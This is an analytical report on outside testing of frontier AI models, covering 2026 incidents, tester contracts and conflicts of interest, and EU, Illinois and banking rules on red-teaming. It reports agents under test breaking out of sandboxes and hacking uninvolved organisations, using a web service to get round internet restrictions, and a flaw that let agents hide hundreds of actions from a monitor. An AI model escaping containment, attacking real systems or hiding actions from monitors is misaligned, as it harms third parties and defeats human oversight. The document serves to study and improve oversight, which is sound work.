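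AISI was the only one of the four testers to notice the problem before a client or a target did. This is probably more because it has a security team that watches its network than because it is part of the government, and a private firm could hire such a team. AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself, so it caught the activity through general monitoring. None of the four had a monitor that stopped the first harmful action as it happened.

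The government institute, AISI, was slower than Irregular in at least one respect. It took six days from detection to warn OpenAI, while Irregular took two days after hearing from Anthropic, though AISI was investigating from scratch.

### Why the testers can't be ranked

The published rates give almost no indication of which organisation was more careful, because they measure different things. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8%, which is about 1,900 times the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's first review. But AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. AISI's figure also comes from a single challenge with internet access in every run, whereas Anthropic's comes from a large collection of tests, many of which may have had no open connection.

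Incident counts don't give a fair comparison either. onyxdigital, an independent blog, notes that one contractor appears in four of the six incidents that organisations had disclosed by 5 August. That makes hired firms look responsible for two thirds of the problem, but the six incidents involved only three testers: one firm, one institute and one developer. A fair comparison would also need the number of tests that each kind of organisation ran without an incident, which nobody has published.

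Reporting is also voluntary, which favours testers that look less carefully or disclose less. If AISI had not been monitoring its network, it might have found nothing to report. Google's case became public only when The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.

Outsiders have since found activity that no developer had reported. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents that used a public web-security service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The activity goes back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident previously reported in this group. They linked some of it to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

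Disclosure to the affected organisation can also be slow. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that an OpenAI model in training gained access to non-public files on an Australian government statistics service on 18 June. OpenAI notified the agency responsible on 10 September, 12 weeks later. By then OpenAI had published its accounts of the Hugging Face, AISI and Irregular incidents, but the public still didn't know about some of its other failures.

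## Who pays the tester and who decides what is published

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI and the four groups have disclosed more about the terms than any cybersecurity firm appears to have disclosed about its own, so the agreements are a useful standard for judging commercial testing contracts.

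In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and six technology companies. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The newsletter writer thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company didn't mention Altman's much stronger promise.

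### What the four assessors may see

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, and approved employees |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal calculations to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
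| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, and approved researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

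Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

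Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve individual assessors in many cases. Some restrictions are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models and source code. But a security check on a researcher is different from a veto over who does the research, and a developer that holds both powers can easily use one as the other.

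The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the assessors' access. As thezvi noted, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, so even excellent, candid work from all four would leave that question unanswered.

Readers could more easily judge such work if assessors stated its depth in a standard way. AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Readers could then tell a six-week review of selected tests from a long investigation with full access, when both can now be published simply as an "independent assessment".

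### What OpenAI may withhold

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad. All three grounds are legitimate but broad. Nearly everything about how a company trains a frontier model is intellectual property, and Apollo can't easily judge whether a document it has never seen is too sensitive to share.

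Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

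The agreement further restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a planned test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that insiders are best placed to provide.

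Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. This is probably the most valuable concession in the agreement. Readers who know that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion can discount that conclusion, which they might otherwise trust too much.

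The right is already producing useful information. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If the final reports are inconclusive, readers will at least know one of the reasons.

METR and Redwood Research had weaker rights in an earlier pilot, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s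 AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A delay before publication is easier to defend. Security researchers normally give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, because criminals could use the description. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had included time to fix findings among seven principles for outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols on disclosure periods, dispute resolution and conflicts of interest. But a delay needs a fixed end date, or the developer can block publication by never finishing the repair.

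### What a security firm signs

Irregular's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to be public, and neither do Gray Swan's private contracts with its clients. The best available substitute is the sample terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 from its agreements with unnamed outside testers. These terms may come from different contracts.

One clause helps explain the secrecy because it makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. A tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had a right to approve the text. OpenAI can evidently give that permission, since METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI had this right.

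The terms differ considerably from the two arrangements of 2026:

| | Sample terms, 2025 | METR and Redwood's pilot | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester may publish | Non-commercial research that OpenAI has approved in writing | A broad summary | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| When OpenAI may object | The clause lists no grounds, but OpenAI says it checks confidentiality and accuracy | When information is sensitive | When information is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
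| Whether the tester may disclose what OpenAI restricted | Not without permission | Not independently | Yes |

The sample terms make results from tests of hacking ability especially easy to keep secret. One clause exempts non-commercial research on the version of a model that OpenAI has released to the public, but explicitly not research on unreleased versions. Early checkpoints and copies without safeguards are usually never released, so a firm that measures how well a model can hack with its safeguards off would need OpenAI's approval to publish its most important results, even after the model goes on sale.

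Another clause ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By the time a tester is free to publish its report on a model, that model's successor could easily be outdated too. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra only 13 months after GPT-5.

OpenAI lists Irregular's account of GPT-5 among the reports it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before they were published. The account contains no success rates. Irregular may have left them out for brevity, because they were already in the system card, or because OpenAI asked it to. Outsiders can't tell which, and this uncertainty weakens even a completely honest report.

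Payments are also mostly secret. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors payment, either as fees or as free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline fees, as METR historically has, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. No fees for the four new assessments or for Irregular's work appear to be public. OpenAI nonetheless described METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) all as "independent third party labs" in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Readers need to know whether a test was done by a non-profit that refuses fees or a company that depends on them, because the two have different reasons to please the client.

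Developers have good reasons for much of this confidentiality. A report on a model's hacking skills may contain working attacks, and developers fear that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the company's premises. A security firm that works for several developers at once creates at least as much risk of leaks. But none of this requires a developer to hide that it has approval rights, what fee it paid, or how many days the firm had with the model.

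### How an honest tester can become lenient

A tester can produce results that suit the client without lying, because testing involves many decisions that could reasonably go either way, such as whether a half-successful attack counts, whether an odd result deserves another day of work, and whether a weakness is "serious" or "moderate". METR had good reasons to stop counting GPT-5.4's shortcuts as successes, but that decision cut its estimate by about half. If a firm's source of income makes one answer slightly more comfortable than the other, its testers can lean the same way on many small decisions without intending to.

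The financial pressure comes mostly from future contracts. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on results covers the current fee, but a developer can hire someone else next time. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of being rehired after each job. It can expect $0.9/0.1 = 9$ more jobs from that client. If a harsh public report permanently lowers the chance to 80%, the expected number falls to $0.8/0.2 = 4$. At an invented price of $300,000 per job, the report costs the firm $1.5 million in expected revenue, even if the client paid for it in full and did not complain.

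Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on a non-profit tester. METR can survive without OpenAI's money, but it can't test OpenAI's next model before release unless OpenAI gives it access. Lawrence Chan's remark that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies therefore applies to METR as much as to Irregular.

People inside the developer may feel a similar pressure. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may well say less to the next assessor. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. All three saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

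A client can also get reassuring results by setting a narrow scope. If a developer asks a firm to test a model only against individual software flaws, the firm can truthfully report that the model performed poorly, even if its strength lies in long operations. Because the bias comes from the scope, a more honest tester, a second client or a better reputation wouldn't remove it.

Commercial pressure can favour harshness as well as leniency. Firms that sell filters and hardened prompts profit from alarming results, as SPLX did when it tested GPT-5 uninvited. A tester hired by the developer and an uninvited firm that sells protection are therefore likely to be biased in opposite directions. If both report that a model is weak in the same area, the finding is more convincing than either report alone.

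### Whether reputation keeps a firm honest

Security firms can reasonably reply that a firm with several clients depends on its credibility with all of them. If it were caught softening one client's results, the others would have little reason to hire it, so no single client would be worth the risk.

The example above shows when this works. By softening its report, the firm keeps five expected jobs from one client. Suppose it also has $m$ other clients, each worth nine expected jobs, and that all of them leave if they find out. If the chance of discovery is $p$, softening costs $9mp$ jobs on average, so it stops paying when

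$$p > \frac{5}{9m}$$

For a tester with one other client, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery exceeds 56%. With four other clients the threshold falls to 14%, and with nine it falls to 6%. A broad client base therefore gives firms such as Irregular a stronger financial reason to be honest than a tester that depends on one developer.

However, the chance of discovery may be very low. The firm's other clients don't see the private report, the transcripts or the drafts. Public readers usually get a few paragraphs, and others can't easily repeat tests on unreleased versions of a model. Confidentiality terms therefore weaken the mechanism that is supposed to offset the conflict of interest.

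A testing firm's concern for its reputation probably does much more to keep its private findings accurate than to get them published. Developers want accurate private reports so that they can fix dangerous flaws before those flaws become public, but they have much less reason to want candid public reports. A firm could therefore build an excellent reputation among developers by finding every flaw and saying little about them in public.

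No study seems to have compared paid and unpaid testers on the same model, or a firm's private reports with its published ones, but the events of 2026 offer some hints. Irregular waited for its customers' comments before it described its containment failures, and it said nothing that would have revealed Google's involvement. It may have been contractually obliged to keep quiet, but either way the clients' interests came before the public's. The failures also don't seem to have driven away investors or OpenAI, so any damage to Irregular's reputation was apparently mild.

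In the firms' favour, Gray Swan gave bad scores to models from some of its own customers in a tracker that it funded itself. But those customers neither commissioned nor approved the tracker, so it doesn't show what happens when a client has to sign off on the text.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment, published in 2013, that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that others would recheck a sample of their readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system made the reports much more accurate, and factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke from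 a chimney is simpler than testing a frontier model, and some of the auditors may have been plainly corrupt. Still, the auditors hired by factories also had several clients and a reputation to protect, and this didn't keep their reports accurate.

### When someone buys the tester

Larger companies have bought several of the firms that test AI models. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. In 2025, the security vendor Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, and Zscaler, another security vendor, bought SPLX. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo.

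Cisco doesn't compete with the leading developers of frontier models and has many other sources of income, so its testers can risk annoying a developer. The former Robust Intelligence team did so in January 2025, when it published its damaging test of DeepSeek R1. Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence probably made the team less dependent on developers, but it also tied the team to a company that sells protection for AI systems and so benefits from frightening results.

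Lakera and SPLX already sold protection before they were acquired, so the acquisitions changed the size of this conflict of interest more than its direction. Lakera had tested a model for Cohere, and a developer that hires it now has to consider whether Check Point, its new owner, might use the findings in its marketing or products. SPLX published its harsh scores for GPT-5 about three months before Zscaler announced that it was buying SPLX. Future buyers of Zscaler's products should read similar reports as coming from a seller, and the original should have been read the same way.

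OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is a more serious problem, because Promptfoo can no longer act as an outside tester of OpenAI's models, and its tests of other companies' models now come from their competitor. In 2025 Promptfoo published GPT-5's poor score on requests about explosives, and an OpenAI subsidiary would probably not publicise such a result. Promptfoo's testing software is open source, which helps because anyone can inspect it, change the attacks and run them again. However, this protects users of the software better than it protects readers of any scores Promptfoo chooses to publish.

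A less obvious case is Chatterbox Labs, which tested Nova 2 for Amazon. Red Hat now owns the firm, and Red Hat belongs to IBM, which develops the competing Granite models. Contracts and separate teams can keep Amazon's information away from IBM's developers, but Amazon would have to trust a competitor's subsidiary to enforce those limits.

Even a rejected acquisition offer can affect an assessor's independence. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor whose client might make another offer worth billions has a much larger financial interest in the relationship than its fee. Readers should know about such talks, and barring developers from buying a firm for a year or two after an assessment would remove much of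 the temptation.

Each purchase also leaves fewer independent firms for hire. If the remaining firms become harder to replace, they gain bargaining power, which could help them demand better publication rights. But developers would have fewer places to get a second opinion.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Independence matters little if developers ignore what testers find. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, looked for public evidence that developers respond to evaluations. Its paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

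Its researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met their criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

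| Measure | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with such a response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
| Adverse findings that governments or other policymakers visibly took up | 40 of 211 | 19% |

Only one of the 40 policy cases involved binding action.

Developers may have fixed some of the problems in the other 86% of warnings without announcing it or without crediting the tester. If they publicly credit the tester for half of the problems they fix, the true rate is about 28%, not 14%. If they do so for a quarter, it is about 56%. They could have fixed everything only if they gave public credit in about one case in seven, which seems unlikely but isn't impossible.

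The study also starts from published reports, so it misses problems that a firm reports privately and a developer fixes without announcing it. Developers may fix privately reported problems most often, because a company that pays for a test presumably wants to use the results. Black Forest Labs, for example, retrained its models in response to Cinder's attacks. But developers choose which successes to publicize, and a paid report that the client ignored will probably never become public.

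A documented response to a flaw doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. Transformer made this point about OpenAI's unverified fix for the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and METR and Redwood also had a documented response without proof of a successful repair after their summer pilot.

The 86% is therefore best read as a measure of how rarely the public can see a finding lead to a fix. This lack of visibility is still a serious failing, because developers cite outside tests as a reason to trust their models. The Belfer Center compared AI testing with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up.

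Testers could write a simple follow-up requirement into their contracts without waiting for a regulator. For every serious finding, the developer would have to state by a fixed date whether it had changed anything, and the tester would get enough access to retry the attack. The statement wouldn't need to describe the attack, so confidentiality would be a poor reason to refuse.

### A common fund and changing testers

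The Gujarat experiment suggests a more ambitious reform. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on training, and a separate body would choose the tester for each model and pay it a fixed fee. A harsh report would no longer reduce a testing firm's chance of future work, unless the body itself disliked harsh reports. A small developer could also get a serious hacking test that it couldn't afford alone.

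Paying testers from a fund would leave most of the pressure on them in place if the developer still decided which versions they saw, how long they had and what they could publish. The body that assigns testers should therefore also set minimum terms for access and disclosure, and Apollo's right to explain its limits would be a good starting point. The body should not depend on developers for its own budget from year to year, or it would have the same conflict of interest as a tester paid by the developer.

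Rotating the work among firms would add a check on the testers. A firm has good reason not to overlook an obvious flaw in a model if it knows a competitor will examine the next version. Different firms also bring different attacks, so a developer can't keep training its models to resist one firm's style.

Rotating testers is harder in AI than in pollution control, because few firms can do the work. A new tester has to learn the developer's systems, and results from different test suites can't show whether a model has improved. Letting the outgoing firm rerun a small part of its suite alongside the new firm's tests would keep results comparable after the switch. It would also produce results from two security firms on the same model at the same time, which hardly exist today.

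Changing testers frequently would expose more unreleased models to more people, and more of the testers' private questions to developers. Technical protections can help keep the questions private. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers who describe a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Containment is harder, because every new tester is another organisation that might leave a connection open. A firm should have to pass an inspection of its evaluation environment before the fund assigns it any model.

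A full scheme would take years to build, but a group of developers could try the idea on a small scale. Each could pay for one extra hacking test of its next model, have a body that none of them controls pick the firm at random, and agree in advance to publish the firm's report with any removals marked. If randomly chosen firms regularly found more than the developers' usual testers did, that would be the first direct evidence of how much goes unfound under the usual arrangement.

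## Rules on who may test, and the example of banking

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to creating a legal duty to let outsiders test a frontier model. The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so its rules on outside testers don't bind the company.

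The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

### When a developer must go outside

A signatory must have both its own staff and independent external evaluators test such a model before putting it on the market. Every signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories are most likely to bring in a security firm such as Irregular for the cyberattack risk, although a non-profit or even one qualified person could do the work. The evaluations must also check whether safeguards hold under attack, which is closer to Gray Swan's work.

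The Code doesn't specify how much of the testing outsiders must do. A developer could run a hundred hacking tests itself, hire a firm for one more, and probably satisfy the wording. It would have to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, why it chose that firm and what access it gave them.

The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, and no known difference in design or safeguards may materially increase the risk.

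This is sensible for minor updates, but quick benchmarks can miss a large improvement, such as the one from o3 to GPT-5 that XBOW's tests caught and OpenAI's missed. The older model can also serve as the reference simply because it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, as o3 was, if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. On cyber risk, GPT-5 might therefore have met the benchmark condition. (OpenAI did use outside testers for GPT-5, and the model would still have had to meet the other conditions.)

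The other exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to postpone the release.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential material it needs to see. The Code suggests that expertise can be shown by a PhD, by having developed a widely used evaluation method, or by three years of relevant work. No organization certifies these qualifications, so the developer judges whether its own tester is qualified.

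An "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and the developer doesn't control its conclusions. Promptfoo clearly couldn't count as independent when evaluating OpenAI's models once OpenAI owned it. Whether a firm with several clients qualifies depends on what counts as financial dependence, and the Code gives no threshold. A firm can probably afford to lose a developer that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 50%. Security firms don't usually publish how much of their income comes from each client.

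Developers must also give evaluators adequate access, time, computing power and engineering support. They may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluator's permission. This keeps test questions private, but it also means an escape could go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered the 2026 intrusions by searching its own test records. Contracts should therefore let the developer monitor runs for escapes, even if it may not use the transcripts for anything else.

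The rules on publication are strongest after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. A firm hired to test the model before release doesn't get this guarantee, and its report goes to the AI Office only as far as its confidentiality terms allow.

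### What small companies get

Small and medium-sized developers, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources" for external evaluations. They can also put less detail in their reports to the Office if they lack the capacity. They still need an outside evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies.

The offer doesn't guarantee money or a tester. A start-up that spends 20 business days advertising for a tester at a price no good firm will accept might end up relying on the second exception and selling its model without an outside test. Few small companies train models large enough for the Code to cover, so this gap matters little today. It will matter more if the cost of training at that scale keeps falling.

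### Illinois and California: rules for auditors

Illinois chose a different kind of check in SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins calls the audit requirement the Act's most significant departure from the earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York.

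The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the Act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under those requirements, a developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Suppose the plan promises a hacking test before every release, with a senior manager's approval of the results. A security firm would run the test, and an auditor would look for the test records and the approval. A developer could pass the audit with a very dangerous model because it had followed its own procedures, or get a bad report on a harmless one because nobody had recorded the approval.

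The Act requires a developer to describe in its plan how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, and to comply with that plan. It doesn't directly require anyone to attack a model, but a company that promises an outside hacking test would break the law by skipping it. This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has some useful protections for the audit. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. If the developer removes anything from the published report, it must describe what kind of information it removed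 and why, as far as it safely can.

According to Levi and colleagues, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered and trivial for the largest. The published audit report will probably be a stronger incentive than the fine.

California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require anyone who audits AI systems under state law to enrol first with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. Enrolment is much weaker than accreditation, because auditors would pay a fee and supply information about their services without having to pass a test of skill.

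Most of these rules therefore concern a company's practices:

| Rule | Audit of practices | Attack on the model | Attack on the company's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Mainly by the developer itself, with outside help where appropriate | Yes, by outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Frequent red teaming, and outside security reviews if the developer lacks the expertise |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only if the developer's plan promises it | Only if the developer's plan promises it |
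| California AB 1405, as drafted | Registers the auditors | No | No |

Only the EU Code is likely to bring in a firm such as Irregular. The attacks in the last column are conventional penetration tests, meant mainly to stop someone stealing a model. Many more firms can run these tests, but the tests do not measure how well the model can hack.

### How European banks hire attackers

Central banks in Europe have had detailed rules for hired attackers since 2018, when the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. In a TIBER test, attackers imitate the criminals or spies most likely to target a particular bank and attack the systems it uses every day. National authorities could choose whether to adopt the framework. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory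 for financial companies that regulators select, normally at least every three years. The ECB has since revised TIBER-EU to match DORA.

DORA sets rules for the test in Article 26 and for the testers in Article 27. An outside tester must have a good reputation and proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. It must either be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. It also needs an independent report confirming that it manages the risks of testing soundly, and professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A 2025 regulation supplementing DORA requires the manager of an outside team to have at least five years of experience, and at least two other testers to have two years each.

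DORA also limits in-house testing. A bank may use its own testers only if the authority approves, after checking that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. Even then, the bank must bring in outsiders for every third test. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use outside testers.

Threat intelligence is a separate job from testing, in which a provider studies who might attack the bank, what they would want and which methods they use. If the bank uses its own employees as testers, the threat intelligence must still come from outside, so the same people can't choose an easy attack and then carry it out.

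### One bank test, step by step

Suppose a regulator selects a large bank that handles payments for millions of customers. The bank appoints a small control team to run the test and keeps the test secret from almost everyone else, including the staff who defend its network. The control team lists the services the bank can't do without and proposes which to test. The regulator must approve this scope, so the bank can't leave out its payment system just because it is fragile.

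The control team then hires the threat intelligence provider and the attackers. The provider might find, for example, that a criminal group has been stealing passwords from payment staff at similar banks. It proposes several scenarios based on threats like this, and the control team chooses at least three after hearing from the authority's test managers.

The attackers turn these into a plan and spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry it out. They might steal an employee's password with a convincing email, use it to get into the network, and look for a way to approve a false payment. They stop before any real money moves. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a small advantage, such as an ordinary employee's account, so that they can still test the later stages. The team can also suspend the test if something is about to break.

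The bank's defenders learn only afterwards that the attack was a test. The attackers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders have ten weeks to describe what they noticed and how they responded. Both sides go through the attack together, a step called purple teaming. In this example, they might find that an alarm went off on the second day but nobody knew who should act on it.

Finally, the bank sends the authority a summary and a remediation plan that lists the causes of each weakness, the planned fixes and the people responsible. The authority confirms in writing that the bank carried out the test properly, and regulators in other EU countries can accept this confirmation instead of demanding another test. The confirmation doesn't mean that the bank is secure or that it has finished the fixes.

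### Which banking rules would have helped

| Weakness in AI testing | Nearest banking rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A test environment open to the internet by mistake | Independent report on the tester's risk management | Moderate, since an audit can miss one faulty set-up |
| Break-ins at companies that never agreed to a test | Compulsory insurance | Better chance of compensation, but little direct prevention |
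| A developer that sets too narrow a scope | Authority approves the scope, and a separate provider studies the threats | Strong |
| Only a few days of testing | At least 12 weeks of attacks | Strong |
| No outside confirmation of a fix | Remediation plan goes to the authority | Moderate, since DORA doesn't require the same testers to attack again |
| A developer that controls publication | None, because results go to the authority and not the public | None |
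| A developer that chooses and pays its tester | None, because banks do this too | Little, apart from the authority's checks |

A regulator would probably have helped most after Irregular's failures. If it had overseen tests at all four affected developers, it could have demanded a full list of cases in July and warned everyone at once, but only after someone had noticed the fault.

Incident reporting rules might not have achieved the same result. EU Code signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days of learning about it, and some of the 2026 intrusions might qualify. Illinois defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. In most cases it requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so a stolen database would probably not count.

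An insurer that might have to pay for a break-in has a reason to ask how the tester isolates its machines. A policy could also compensate the victims. An insurer might accept that leaving a connection open was negligence but still dispute a claim for damage caused by actions the model took on its own, so an AI tester's policy should explicitly cover the actions of the models being tested.

Banking's use of separate threat intelligence would be fairly easy to copy for frontier AI. Each year, a government institute could publish a list of likely attackers and their goals, rather than leaving firms such as Irregular to choose the threats. Every developer's tester would have to cover the list, which would also make results from different firms a little easier to compare.

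### Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank tests its own defenses with attackers whose skill and reputation it has checked. In a test of hacking ability, the attacker is the model being tested, and nobody knows yet what it can do or whether it will respect limits. An accreditation body can examine Irregular's staff but not a model that OpenAI has just trained. The experienced people who run a bank test know that the systems are real and can stop when something looks dangerous. In 2026, several models either did not identify real systems as real or did not stop when something looked dangerous.

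The comparison with banking works better for safeguard tests, where the model is the target rather than the attacker. Rules on experience and insurance would apply to these tests with few changes.

Bank tests also take longer. The twelve-week attack lasts at least 28 times as long as Irregular's usual turnaround, though a bank's attackers follow far fewer scenarios. A bank test can easily take 30 weeks after the preparation ends, including up to ten weeks for the defenders' report and eight for the bank's final documents. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra after 13 months, so if a developer followed the banking timetable, a model's first test could take up more than half its time as the flagship. Most of the attack would have to take place before release, on a version close to the final one.

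Threat intelligence is also limited to what known groups have done, while a new model may be dangerous because it enables an attack that no group has managed before. Testers need a list of likely attackers, but they also need to explore the model's abilities without relying on that list.

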